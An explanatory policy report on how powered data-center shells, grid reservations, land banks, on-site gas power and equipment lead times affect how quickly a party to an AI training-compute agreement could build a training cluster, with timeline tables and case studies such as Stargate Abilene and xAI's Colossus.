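# Powered Data-Center Shells, Grid Reservations and Land Banks in an Agreement to Limit AI Training Compute

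## What powered shells, grid reservations and land banks are

A powered shell is a finished data-center building with grid power delivered to it, but without cooling, computer chips or most of its internal electrical gear. A grid reservation is a contractual right to draw a stated amount of power at a site from a stated date. A land bank is a stock of sites that a company or government has bought or optioned for data centers, often with permits, and has barely begun to build on. Chips go into a data center last, so a developer can hold any of these for a long time before the chips arrive.

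Training, the long computation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from data, takes thousands of specialised chips for a leading model. Most of the international agreements that researchers have proposed to limit training (compute agreements) would therefore work by counting, tracking and inspecting chips. Powered shells, grid reservations and land banks matter to arms control because a country could keep to every chip limit in such an agreement and still own buildings, power contracts and permitted land that would let it install chips quickly. A prepared site is any site of this kind with no AI chips installed. A party's latent capacity is the training compute that it lacks now but could install within a stated time by using its prepared sites.

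### From bare field to training cluster

A developer who wants 100 megawatts (MW) of AI computing on a field outside a town can buy the field, or pay its owner for an option, which is the right to buy it at a fixed price before a fixed date. Options cost far less than land, so one company can hold options on many more sites than it will build on.

The next step is to get permits, which include planning consent for the buildings and environmental permits, including air-quality permits for backup generators or gas turbines. Governments sometimes complete some of this permitting in advance. France has twelve sites where the land permitting is already complete, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper on data-center economics from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

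Meanwhile the developer asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers there model whether the existing lines and transformers can carry another 100 MW at the hour of highest demand, and list the equipment the grid would need. If the developer accepts the terms, the two sides create the grid reservation by signing a contract that fixes the amount of power and the date. A request still in the queue gives no right to power, and some requests are for projects that nobody will build.

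Contractors then build the substation, which lowers the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use, and the building itself. During fit-out, they install switchgear, backup batteries, pumps and pipes for liquid cooling, racks and network cabling. The servers with the AI chips arrive only after fit-out. Technicians install them and test the power and cooling under load, then the individual machines, then the network that lets thousands of chips work on one computation. Training can start once those tests pass.

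The path divides into five readiness stages.

| Readiness stage | What the developer of the 100 MW site has | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Land held | Ownership of the field, or an option on it | Permits and everything after them |
| Permitted | Consent to build and operate | A firm supply of power, the building, fit-out, chips |
| Power contracted | A signed right to 100 MW from a stated date, or an equivalent on-site supply | Power delivered to a finished building, fit-out, chips |
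| Powered shell | A finished building that can draw its power | Fit-out, chips |
| Fitted out without chips | Working power distribution, cooling, racks and network | Chips and final testing |

The third stage includes on-site supply because a site with its own gas turbines may need no grid reservation. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites an analysis by the research firm Cleanview in which about 30 percent of planned US data centers are expected to use on-site power. A rule that covered only grid contracts would miss them.

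Real projects can also be at several stages at once. At a large Amazon-Anthropic data center in Indiana, construction and air-quality permitting went ahead in parallel. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, came online in phases. It received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and by December was running an estimated 100,000 of them on more than 200 MW. Because one campus can contain a running cluster, a powered shell and a bare plot, a readiness stage makes sense only for a single building or block of megawatts.

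Two other kinds of building are easy to confuse with a powered shell. The first is a building whose walls and roof are finished before the power arrives. It may look the same as a powered shell, but its stage depends on its power supply, so without a power contract it is only a permitted site, however complete the structure. The second is what the trade calls a "turnkey" data center, which differs from a powered shell because the builder fits it out and hands it over ready for the customer's servers. In a legal text, listing the equipment present is safer than using the word "turnkey", which is also applied to sites without a finished hall. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use it for France's pre-selected sites, which are advertised for their completed land permitting or, at four sites near power stations, almost immediate grid connection.

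### Megawatts, chips and FLOP

Developers describe a site's size by how much power it can draw, in megawatts. Researchers convert this to computing capacity using the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets that unit at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip alone draws 700 watts, and the equipment around it draws additional power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 MW, so a 100 MW site would hold about 100,000.

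That conversion understates what newer chips can do in the same building. Chip designers keep raising computation per watt, so a shell that stands empty for three years can then support more computing with the same megawatts.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute equals the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the run's length in seconds. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100 chip, and a 50 percent share, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each H100-equivalent then does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. At that rate, 16 of them need two years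 to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 need 1.2 days.

These numbers bear on breakout time, which here means the time from a decision to break or leave an agreement to the completion of a training run that it forbids. Scher and colleagues use the term for the time between a group's first attempt at a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and its success. The narrower definition used here is more useful for comparing sites, because it is possible to calculate how long a run of a given size will take but not to predict when an attempt at superintelligence will succeed.

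The 100 MW site, when full of chips, can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Under a limit that low, almost all of the breakout time is spent before the run starts, on finding the chips, finishing the site, installing and testing. Preparing a site in advance shortens the building work but does not supply the chips.

### Why firms build before they have chips

Delaying a data center is expensive compared with holding an empty building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100 MW AI data center in ten countries over a twelve-year life, using construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue as inputs. In the United States, each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million. The researchers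 conclude that companies should be willing to pay at least double the US power price to start one year sooner.

The model rests mainly on public data and on assumptions its authors call contestable, and they put more weight on the trends than on any single figure. The ordering matters most here, and it fits how developers behave. One Wall Street analyst told the authors that anybody with power ready for a chip will find customers, whatever the power costs.

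Most of the loss is delayed revenue. A 100 MW facility full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A company that trains its own models also loses the research it would have done in the meantime. But computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost and typically comes at the end of construction, so the owner of a powered shell has spent only a small part of the eventual total.

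That makes a shell without a tenant a reasonable bet. The owner spends money early so that it can later sell a faster start to a customer who has chips, or money for chips, but nowhere to put them. The $550 million is roughly the most such a customer would pay for a site that is ready a year earlier than the alternative, not the owner's profit. The incentive to build early may also grow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect operators to sign longer contracts with chip designers or to produce their own chips, with delivery dates fixed in advance. Chips could then sit in warehouses for lack of power, so a careful operator would keep spare powered space for them.

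Governments prepare sites for commercial reasons too. Besides the French programme, the United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones offer faster planning approval and grid connections, and India's central government encourages its states to identify ready-to-operate locations. State involvement in preparing a site is therefore weak evidence of a plan to evade a treaty.

Yet a government that expected a compute agreement, but doubted it would last, would want these assets. They are lawful under a limit on chips and keep much of their value whether the agreement survives or collapses. The substation and the contract are the same whatever the motive. Motives can also change after construction. For example, a developer who builds for a tenant, then loses the tenant because an agreement has frozen the supply of chips, has an unplanned hedge. Once such an agreement took effect, every unfinished data center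 would become latent capacity. A rule would have to depend on what a site can do and how soon, since the reason for building it will seldom be provable.

### What proposed agreements limit

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals that contain concrete measures for verification or enforcement. Four set compute thresholds: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "pause button" for large training runs; *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI; and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025). The other four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and one each by Wasil and colleagues,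 Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart.

The table gives the thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The megawatt figures and the times for a full 100 MW site follow from the conversions above.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Time for a full 100 MW site to get there | Bans clusters faster than | Licenses or monitors from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 hours | No separate ban | 10²² FLOP, or clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
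| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 117 days | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10 MW) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 0.1 MW) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 117 days | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100 MW) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1 MW) |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, and they expect an expert panel to revise the number, so their entry is less firm than it looks. Scher and colleagues add a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

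The highest compute limit is a thousand times the lowest, and the choice of limit changes which prepared sites matter. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a 1 MW room could finish a forbidden run in under twelve days. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a 10 MW site would need more than three years, so only the large shells are a concern.

No threshold in the table applies to a site without chips, and the enforcement measures have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten sort these measures into 34 categories under three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. None of the categories covers an empty site, so a party with a gigawatt of powered shells and no undeclared chips would pass a check on all three tasks. Five of the eight proposals include power monitoring, but that method detects heavy, steady loads, and an empty shell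 draws almost no power. The categories are broad, so a minor clause on empty buildings could have been included in one of them without being named, though a major clause would be hard to overlook.

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez goes further than the draft treaties. It would ban new data-center construction, which would stop sites long before any chips arrived. Fortune carried an Associated Press report on the bill in March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes the proposal as unlikely to take effect.

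In one of the international proposals, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest auditing facilities that host high-risk chips. The measure that comes closest to regulating the site itself is a penalty that would let governments restrict electricity and internet connections for actors who break the rules. It applies only after a violation and puts no duty on the owner of an empty data-center hall.

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest, in several places:

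- Article II defines "AI hardware" to include power supplies and cooling equipment, which would cover much of a fitted-out hall. The operative articles then use the term for powering equipment off, surrendering it or destroying it, and never for declaring it. The duty to declare, in Article V, attaches to facilities that hold more than 16 H100-equivalents.
- Article VI lets the treaty's executive council cap annual chip production, so that no party builds up excess manufacturing capacity for a rapid breakout. This is the argument for limiting latent capacity, applied to chip factories and not to data centers.
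- Article XV requires a party that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and to give up or disable its chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The draft gives chip-making equipment as an example and does not define the phrase. A powered shell might qualify, but the question would come up only as the party was leaving.
- An appendix on early confidence-building steps has the United States and China exchange data-center locations and capacities each year. The exchange concerns high-consequence AI systems that already exist, so an empty site falls outside it.

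The same draft would also create prepared sites. Parties have 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared facilities, and according to the commentary on Article V, they may have to build more data-center capacity to hold them. A party doing this to comply would fit out halls before the chips arrived, and satellite images could not distinguish those halls from ones prepared in case the agreement ended.

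## Estimating how soon a prepared site could run a training cluster

An estimate of how soon a prepared site could run a training cluster starts from the jobs still to be done. Many of them happen at the same time, so adding up their lengths would greatly overstate the total. Project managers instead use the critical-path method, which bases the estimate on the longest chain of jobs that must be done in order, because shortening any other job would not bring the finish forward.

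Building a data center involves five main tracks: permits, power supply, the building, electrical equipment and cooling equipment. Contractors normally cannot build before the permits come through, so the analyst adds the months left on those two tracks and counts them as one. The analyst then takes the track with the most months left and adds the time for the installation and testing that must wait for it. The total is the time until the first chips are running, provided that the party has chips to install.

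The time to add at the end depends on which track finishes last. If the roof or the switchgear is late, crews still have to do the whole fit-out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centers using satellite images and permits, allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation for interior fit-out, rack installation and network integration. If only the power is late, crews can fit out the halls while they wait, then install the servers and test them under load once it arrives. One to three months is a fair allowance for that last step, though this figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

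Suppose a 100 MW building will have its roof in six months, its chillers in five and its switchgear in nine, and the grid operator has promised power in fourteen. Fit-out takes five months after the switchgear arrives, so the equipment would be ready in fourteen months. The cluster would run one to three months after grid power arrives, which is fifteen to seventeen months from now. If the owner brings in gas turbines early, the cluster would run in fourteen months, once the switchgear has arrived and fit-out is done. Buying switchgear from another company's stock would not help on its own, because the site would still be waiting for power. Doing both would cut the time to eleven months, six for the roof and five for fit-out.

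For a 100 MW site in the United States, the method gives these ranges:

| Readiness stage | What usually takes longest | Months left if the main equipment is in storage or about to arrive | Months left if nothing is on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land held | Permits and planning, then construction | 24–54 | 24–54 |
| Permitted | Power | 18–30 | 18–30 |
| Power contracted | The building, or the substation's transformer | 12–18 | 13–27 |
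| Powered shell | Switchgear and cooling | 5–6 | 12–15 |
| Fitted out without chips | Installing and testing servers | 1–3 | 1–3 |

The ranges come from different sources, and some are better supported than others. For a powered shell, the low figure is Epoch AI's 150 days, or the six months it assumes for a Texas campus, based on construction dates in state filings. Waiting until the day of the decision to order switchgear and cooling adds seven to nine months. For a site with contracted power, the data firm Sightline Climate puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A substation transformer that has not been ordered takes one to two years to arrive, and testing follows. For a permitted site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 18 months with on-site power and 30 with a grid connection. For bare land, McKinsey's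 *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* gives 12 to 36 months from a request for services to the start of construction, not including the build itself.

Individual sites can fall well outside these ranges. A site whose grid reservation starts in three years needs three years plus testing time, even if the building is finished, unless its owner finds power elsewhere.

The table also covers only the time to first operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume another year before all 100 MW are in use. That year hardly matters under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a party could exceed with the first phase alone, but a party would need most of the site to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

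### Where each clock starts

Published timelines for data centers differ partly because they start from different events. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the time from project approval to running chips in ten countries. Their estimates include about 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. The Emirati figure excludes the effects of the war with Iran, which the researchers considered separately by testing delays of six months and a year.

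The figures measure time from the developer's announcement of the project or, if that date is unavailable, from the reported start of construction. They end at first operation where that date is known. Developers usually announce a data center only once they have a permit, so the figures apply to a site that already has one. They exclude the earlier land permitting and planning, which developers seldom publish and often contract out.

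The US figure rests on Epoch AI's database, which covered 23 US data centers in April 2026, 20 of them with a start date. Projects relying mainly on on-site power took an average of 13 months to reach their first phase, while those relying on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months, reasoning that grid queues had lengthened since the earlier projects and that the database may over-represent unusually large and fast sites. The US figure of 24 months is the midpoint of these two estimates, so 18 or 30 is a better estimate for a particular American site, depending on its main source of power.

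The US estimate comes with moderate to high confidence, and the others with moderate to low confidence. The estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected project in India, for instance, relies heavily on two data centers built by one company, Colt. China is not among the ten countries covered, which is a serious gap for anyone drafting a US-China agreement.

A permitted land bank saves the time between buying land and getting permits, which can be the longest part of a project. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Since a permitted US site takes 18 to 30 months, the earlier steps in such a project would take at least a year and a half.

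The Indian case supports the same conclusion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast the 13 months OpenAI needed for its first phase at Abilene, Texas, with the six years Colt needed in Mumbai, but they counted Colt's six years from the purchase of the land. Their appendix gives a Colt project in Mumbai a timeline of about three and a half years. If both figures describe the same site, the shorter timeline began about two and a half years after Colt bought the land.

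Epoch AI records three dates for each campus. The first is the start of construction, marked by visible land clearing or building work that satellite images or local permits confirm. The second is first operation, the earliest sign of a live electrical load, which Epoch AI infers from official documents or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment. The third is when the whole campus can draw 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the time from construction start to 1 GW at 1 to 3.6 years, though the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for a site in Memphis.

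The second of those dates often depends on the 150-day allowance, which Epoch AI uses by default. Epoch AI postpones the date if cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days. Fit-out times calculated from its dates would therefore partly reflect this assumption, and so may the averages that Phillips-Robins and colleagues drew from the database. Operators' commissioning records would be better evidence, but operators have little reason to publish them.

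Schedules are also more reliable for sites under construction than for sites where building has not started. Sightline Climate warned in February 2026 that up to half of the data-center projects due that year could be late. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis dispute this. In six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1 percent for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for space that others build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells those forecasts, so it has a stake in the dispute. But the two firms agree on which projects are most doubtful. Sightline Climate counted up to 11 GW with no sign of construction, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that most delays and cancellations affect projects at that stage. An estimate for a powered shell should therefore have a narrower range than one for an announced site where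 construction has not begun.

### Three fast builds

OpenAI energised the 147 MW first phase of its Stargate campus at Abilene in 13 months. Epoch AI had expected 600 MW by the start of April 2026, but according to its *Changelog*, a post by Oracle implied that only about 200 MW was operating on 22 April, all in the two first-phase buildings. That 200 MW is IT power, which goes to the computing equipment, and the whole facility, including cooling, typically needs about 1.3 times as much. Epoch AI also moved its date for the seventh and eighth buildings from July to November.

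Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026. The April and November figures are both outside estimates, but if they are roughly right, about 600 MW went from unfinished or empty buildings to running chips in a little over six months. This fits the table's five to six months for a powered shell with its equipment at hand. An inspector who counted only working chips in April would have seen about a quarter of what the campus held by November.

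Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its first Colossus cluster in a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, as the property news site Bisnow reported in *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Other dates make a build time of about four months plausible. Cleanview reports that mobile generators arrived in June 2024 and that the first cluster was drawing power in September. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100-equivalents to 2 September 2024 and the second 100,000 to February 2025.

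By the readiness stages, that factory was far from a powered shell. It had walls and a roof, but xAI relied on mobile gas generators at first and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. It was at best a permitted site, for which the table gives 18 to 30 months.

xAI repeated the approach with Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025, and six months later the site had 200 MW of capacity, according to a SemiAnalysis report that Bisnow summarised. SemiAnalysis put comparable clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI at around 15 months. The six months may flatter xAI a little. The company had not yet raised the money for all the chips that Nvidia had set aside for it, so 200 MW of capacity need not have meant 200 MW of working chips. By August 2026, 17 months after the purchase, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated 946 MW of IT power.

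Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat Colossus 1 as unrepresentative, which is right for a commercial forecast because few companies would run turbines without permits and fight the lawsuits afterwards. But a government that had decided to break a compute agreement could waive its own air-quality rules and take turbines and crews from other projects. The unusual conditions at the Memphis sites are close to those of a deliberate breakout, so four to six months is a sensible lower bound for a state that has a large industrial building, a gas supply and the equipment to put inside.

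Industrial buildings other than data-center shells could also house a training cluster. OpenAI and its partners plan to use a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, which already has a connected substation and could probably hold no more than 0.3 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. An inventory of data-center shells alone would omit such buildings.

### Gas turbines in place of a grid connection

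A grid reservation is most valuable where there is no other way to get power. Knuhtsen and colleagues report grid waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, so a developer who already holds a reservation there has an advantage that newcomers cannot quickly obtain. But a nearby developer without a reservation may be able to generate power on site using gas from a pipeline. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power cuts the time to first operation from 30 months with a grid connection to 18.

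Many developers have drawn the same conclusion. The Better Data Center Project, which studies data-center energy use, counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity in *How AI is powered* (2026). Much of that capacity may never be built, but the total shows that companies regard the grid as one option among several.

The turbines can also be off-site. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, about six miles from the data center. Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines there for a year without a permit, and it soon had seven, with a total capacity of around 245 MW. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have crossed the state line to get faster approval.

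Permission for such arrangements can be contested for years. In May 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the first Memphis site, where xAI had a permit for 15. In September 2026, Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, described dozens of temporary turbines and continuing fights over permits and pollution, but these disputes did not stop the clusters from running.

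On-site power has its own critical path, which can be long, as at Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The developers planned two separate gas-fired microgrids, which were each expected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter air-permit rules. State officials found that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less.

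The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state land office had refused a route across its land in March, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the alternatives. In June, Oracle still told investors that customers would have the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

A government in a hurry could have overruled the land office and the regulator, but it would still have had to lay the gas pipe. An analyst assessing a site without a grid reservation should therefore look for a nearby gas main with spare capacity, which serves much the same purpose as a signed power contract.

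Turbines are scarce too. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe waits of several years for new ones, and buyers commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site power systems. Renting is faster, but the rental fleet is small. According to Cleanview, the rental firm Solaris has committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, which is 67 percent of an order book of around 1,700 MW. That leaves little for a second customer of the same size. A single 100 MW site, which needs perhaps 130 MW with cooling, would take less than a tenth of the order book. On-site power can therefore reduce the need for a grid reservation much more easily for one or two breakout sites than for a national programme of several gigawatts.

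### Tents, modules and finished buildings

The building is the easiest part of a prepared site to replace. In 2025 Meta put AI clusters into climate-controlled fabric structures, known in the trade as tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules inside. Crews began clearing land at one site on 27 April, and the first structures stood eight weeks later. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by the satellite-monitoring firm SynMax, ranks this project as the fastest of the 138 it reviewed.

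Tents are still unusual, and SynMax excluded them from its median. Even without them, the median US build in 2025 was five months shorter than older planning figures, and the largest campuses went up at least as fast as mid-sized ones. SynMax attributes this partly to standardised modular designs. These findings cover only projects that broke ground. Meta built some sites quickly, but its 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average.

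Prefabrication speeds up construction of a data center's shell more than installation of the equipment inside. DataOne, the developer of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months using precast and prefabricated parts, but late deliveries pushed that to six. The shell went up remarkably fast, but satellite images from mid-December 2025 still showed crews installing the second batch of chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the total at 10 to 11 months, which they call very fast by industry standards. That is still more than twice as long as DataOne first planned, which is a reason to discount any date announced by a first-time builder.

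Construction budgets also show how little of a data center exists when the walls are up, although cost is a poor measure of time. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre cost trends* attributes 9 percent of the construction cost of a liquid-cooled US data center to the shell and architectural work, 33 percent to mechanical equipment and 48 percent to electrical equipment. A powered shell's value comes from its power connection, since a party that has power but no building can house the cluster in a tent.

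### Current waits for equipment

The wait for equipment often determines how soon a site with power can run a training cluster. Linesight, a construction consultancy, gives equipment lead times for the Americas in *Supply chain*, based partly on a survey of suppliers in the second quarter of 2026. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) is the most recent broad estimate of lead times for substation transformers, and Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* has averages from a year earlier. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives upper figures for lead times in North America.

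| Equipment | What it does | Time from order to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Lower the transmission line's voltage at the substation | Over 12 months for most and over 24 for the largest (Rystad Energy); 128 weeks on average in mid-2025 (Wood Mackenzie) |
| Large generators | Mostly supply backup power | 100–105 weeks (Linesight) |
| Switchgear | Distributes power and isolates faults | Low 30s to 40 weeks (Linesight); up to 80 weeks for medium voltage (McKinsey) |
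| Battery backup units | Bridge short interruptions | Low 30s to 40 weeks (Linesight) |
| Chillers and other cooling | Remove heat from the halls | About 26–40 weeks (Linesight) |
| Modular cooling units | The same, assembled in a factory | About 38 weeks (Linesight) |

Some of these estimates are far apart. McKinsey's 80 weeks for switchgear is an upper figure, while Linesight describes the wait in much of the market. A party that faced the longer wait and had nothing on order would need about two years to finish a powered shell, well beyond the 12 to 15 months in the stage table. Estimates for the largest transformers vary even more. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported in November 2026 that an order can take more than three years, and several of the main manufacturers have no free slots for three to four years. Rystad Energy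 expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, so these waits may shorten.

According to Linesight, generators determine the schedule of many data centers. A commercial owner with customers to serve will wait two years for backup power. But in most designs the generators are only for outages, and a training run that loses power can restart from its last saved state. A party racing to finish one forbidden run could therefore leave them out, and an analyst who included their lead time would overestimate the breakout time by a year or more.

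Transformers and switchgear ordered today would take a long time to arrive, but large operators usually reserve them while they are still planning a site. A government could do the same and keep the equipment in a warehouse. A powered shell is five to six months from running chips if its switchgear and chillers are already in storage, and 12 to 15 months if they are not. An empty shell with nothing on order is hardly closer to running chips than a bare plot with a power contract and the equipment in storage. Anyone assessing a party's position should therefore ask about its stock of equipment as well as its buildings.

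The lead times above are mostly for the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers are quietly relieving shortages there, and that xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from one of them, Sieyuan. They also describe prefabricated construction as nothing new in China. This indirect evidence suggests that the US ranges would overstate how long a Chinese site with power would need.

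### Shells that do not suit new chips

A prepared site can also lose value while it stands empty, because each new generation of AI servers draws more power per rack. Collie, Brannigan and McLean (2025), in *Data Centres*, expect traditional designs to become increasingly obsolete for AI equipment, though still adequate for uses such as storage. The main problem is heat, which moving air often cannot remove fast enough, so operators bring liquid cooling to the rack.

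McKinsey's article on data-center design describes three ways to cool servers with liquid. Heat exchangers in the rear door of the rack suit 40 to 60 kilowatts (kW) per rack. Direct-to-chip cooling, which runs liquid through a metal plate on the chip, handles 60 to 120 kW. Immersion, which puts the whole server in a tank of fluid that does not conduct electricity, can reach 150 kW in its more complex form. Direct-to-chip cooling is the most popular, and crews can retrofit it in an existing data center. A party with an old design therefore needs some time and money to adapt it, but the building is seldom useless. The Memphis factory, for example, was usable even though it had not been designed for computers.

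Obsolescence is a bigger problem for a site that is further along. A powered shell has no cooling yet, so its owner can choose a system once the chips are known. A hall fitted out for air-cooled servers in 2023 lacks the right pipes and pumps for liquid cooling, and perhaps the right power distribution for dense racks. If the available chips need liquid cooling, that hall will take as long to finish as a powered shell, 5 to 15 months instead of one to three. The replacement parts may also be hard to find. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reports a Turner & Townsend survey in which 83 percent of experts said that supply chains were not well equipped to deliver advanced cooling.

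How soon a site could start training depends as much on the age of the chips as on the age of the hall. A party that had kept older, air-cooled servers could install them directly in an older hall and start within weeks, though they would do less computation per megawatt. A readiness estimate for a fitted-out hall should therefore name the servers it assumes. An analyst who does not know which chips a party holds should give two estimates, one for older servers and one for newer ones.

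## Checking whether chips or sites set the pace

A hall that is ready for servers in three months adds training capacity in three months only if its owner has chips to put in it. The capacity that a party can add by month *t* is therefore the smaller of two quantities: what its prepared sites can hold by then, and what its available chips can fill. With everything in H100-equivalents:

added capacity(*t*) = min [ sites(*t*), chips(*t*) ]

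A powered shell shortens breakout time only while sites are the scarcer of the two.

The site figure is the megawatts that each site could deliver to working racks by month *t*, divided by the power that one H100-equivalent needs. Racks need floor space, power and cooling together, so a hall with floor space but no electricity counts as zero. The chip figure counts all the chips the party could install by then from storage, factories, foreign suppliers or other data centers.

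Suppose a party has 200,000 H100-equivalents in a warehouse and receives another 20,000 a month. It has no empty hall today, but 300 MW will be ready in month six and 1,000 MW in month twelve. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, the test gives these results:

| Month | Sites can hold | Chips can fill | Added capacity | Scarcer input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 260,000 | 0 | Sites |
| 6 | 300,000 | 320,000 | 300,000 | Sites |
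| 12 | 1,000,000 | 440,000 | 440,000 | Chips |
| 18 | 1,000,000 | 560,000 | 560,000 | Chips |

Another 500 MW shell, also ready in month six, would add 20,000 H100-equivalents in that month but none in month twelve. If the party had fitted out that hall in advance so that it could take chips from month two, 240,000 H100-equivalents could start work four months earlier. The extra hall's value comes from that head start and disappears once the party runs short of chips.

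### How long one full site needs

A site of about 1 GW holds roughly a million H100-equivalents. In 16-bit arithmetic, and assuming that a training run achieves 40 percent of the chips' full speed, it delivers 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Runs at the proposed limits would then take this long:

| Site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW (1,000,000 H100-equivalents) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
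| 100 MW (100,000) | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 10 MW (10,000) | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |

These times are 2.5 times as long as the earlier ones, which assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. The choice of arithmetic can also change how many H100-equivalents a chip counts as, so a legal text has to specify it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in defining an H100-equivalent by peak speed in 8-bit operations, while the draft treaty uses 16-bit operations.

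Even a 29-day run is short compared with the 5 to 15 months needed to finish a powered shell. But the run would take 29 days only if every chip worked from the first day. If capacity rose steadily from nothing to 1 GW over a year, and the run could absorb new chips as they arrived, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP about 145 days after the first chips started. Under a high limit, how fast crews can install racks therefore matters almost as much as when the first racks start running.

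### Where the chips could come from

Chips in storage are the quickest to use, since a party could install and test them in a fitted-out hall within one to three months. Commercial stocks already exist. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which summarises internal emails seen by Business Insider, Amazon expected about $5 billion of racks with Nvidia's GB300 chips in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more each following month. Amazon is holding some of these racks in intermediate warehouses because the data centers they are meant for lack power. An Amazon spokesperson called the storage "best business practice".

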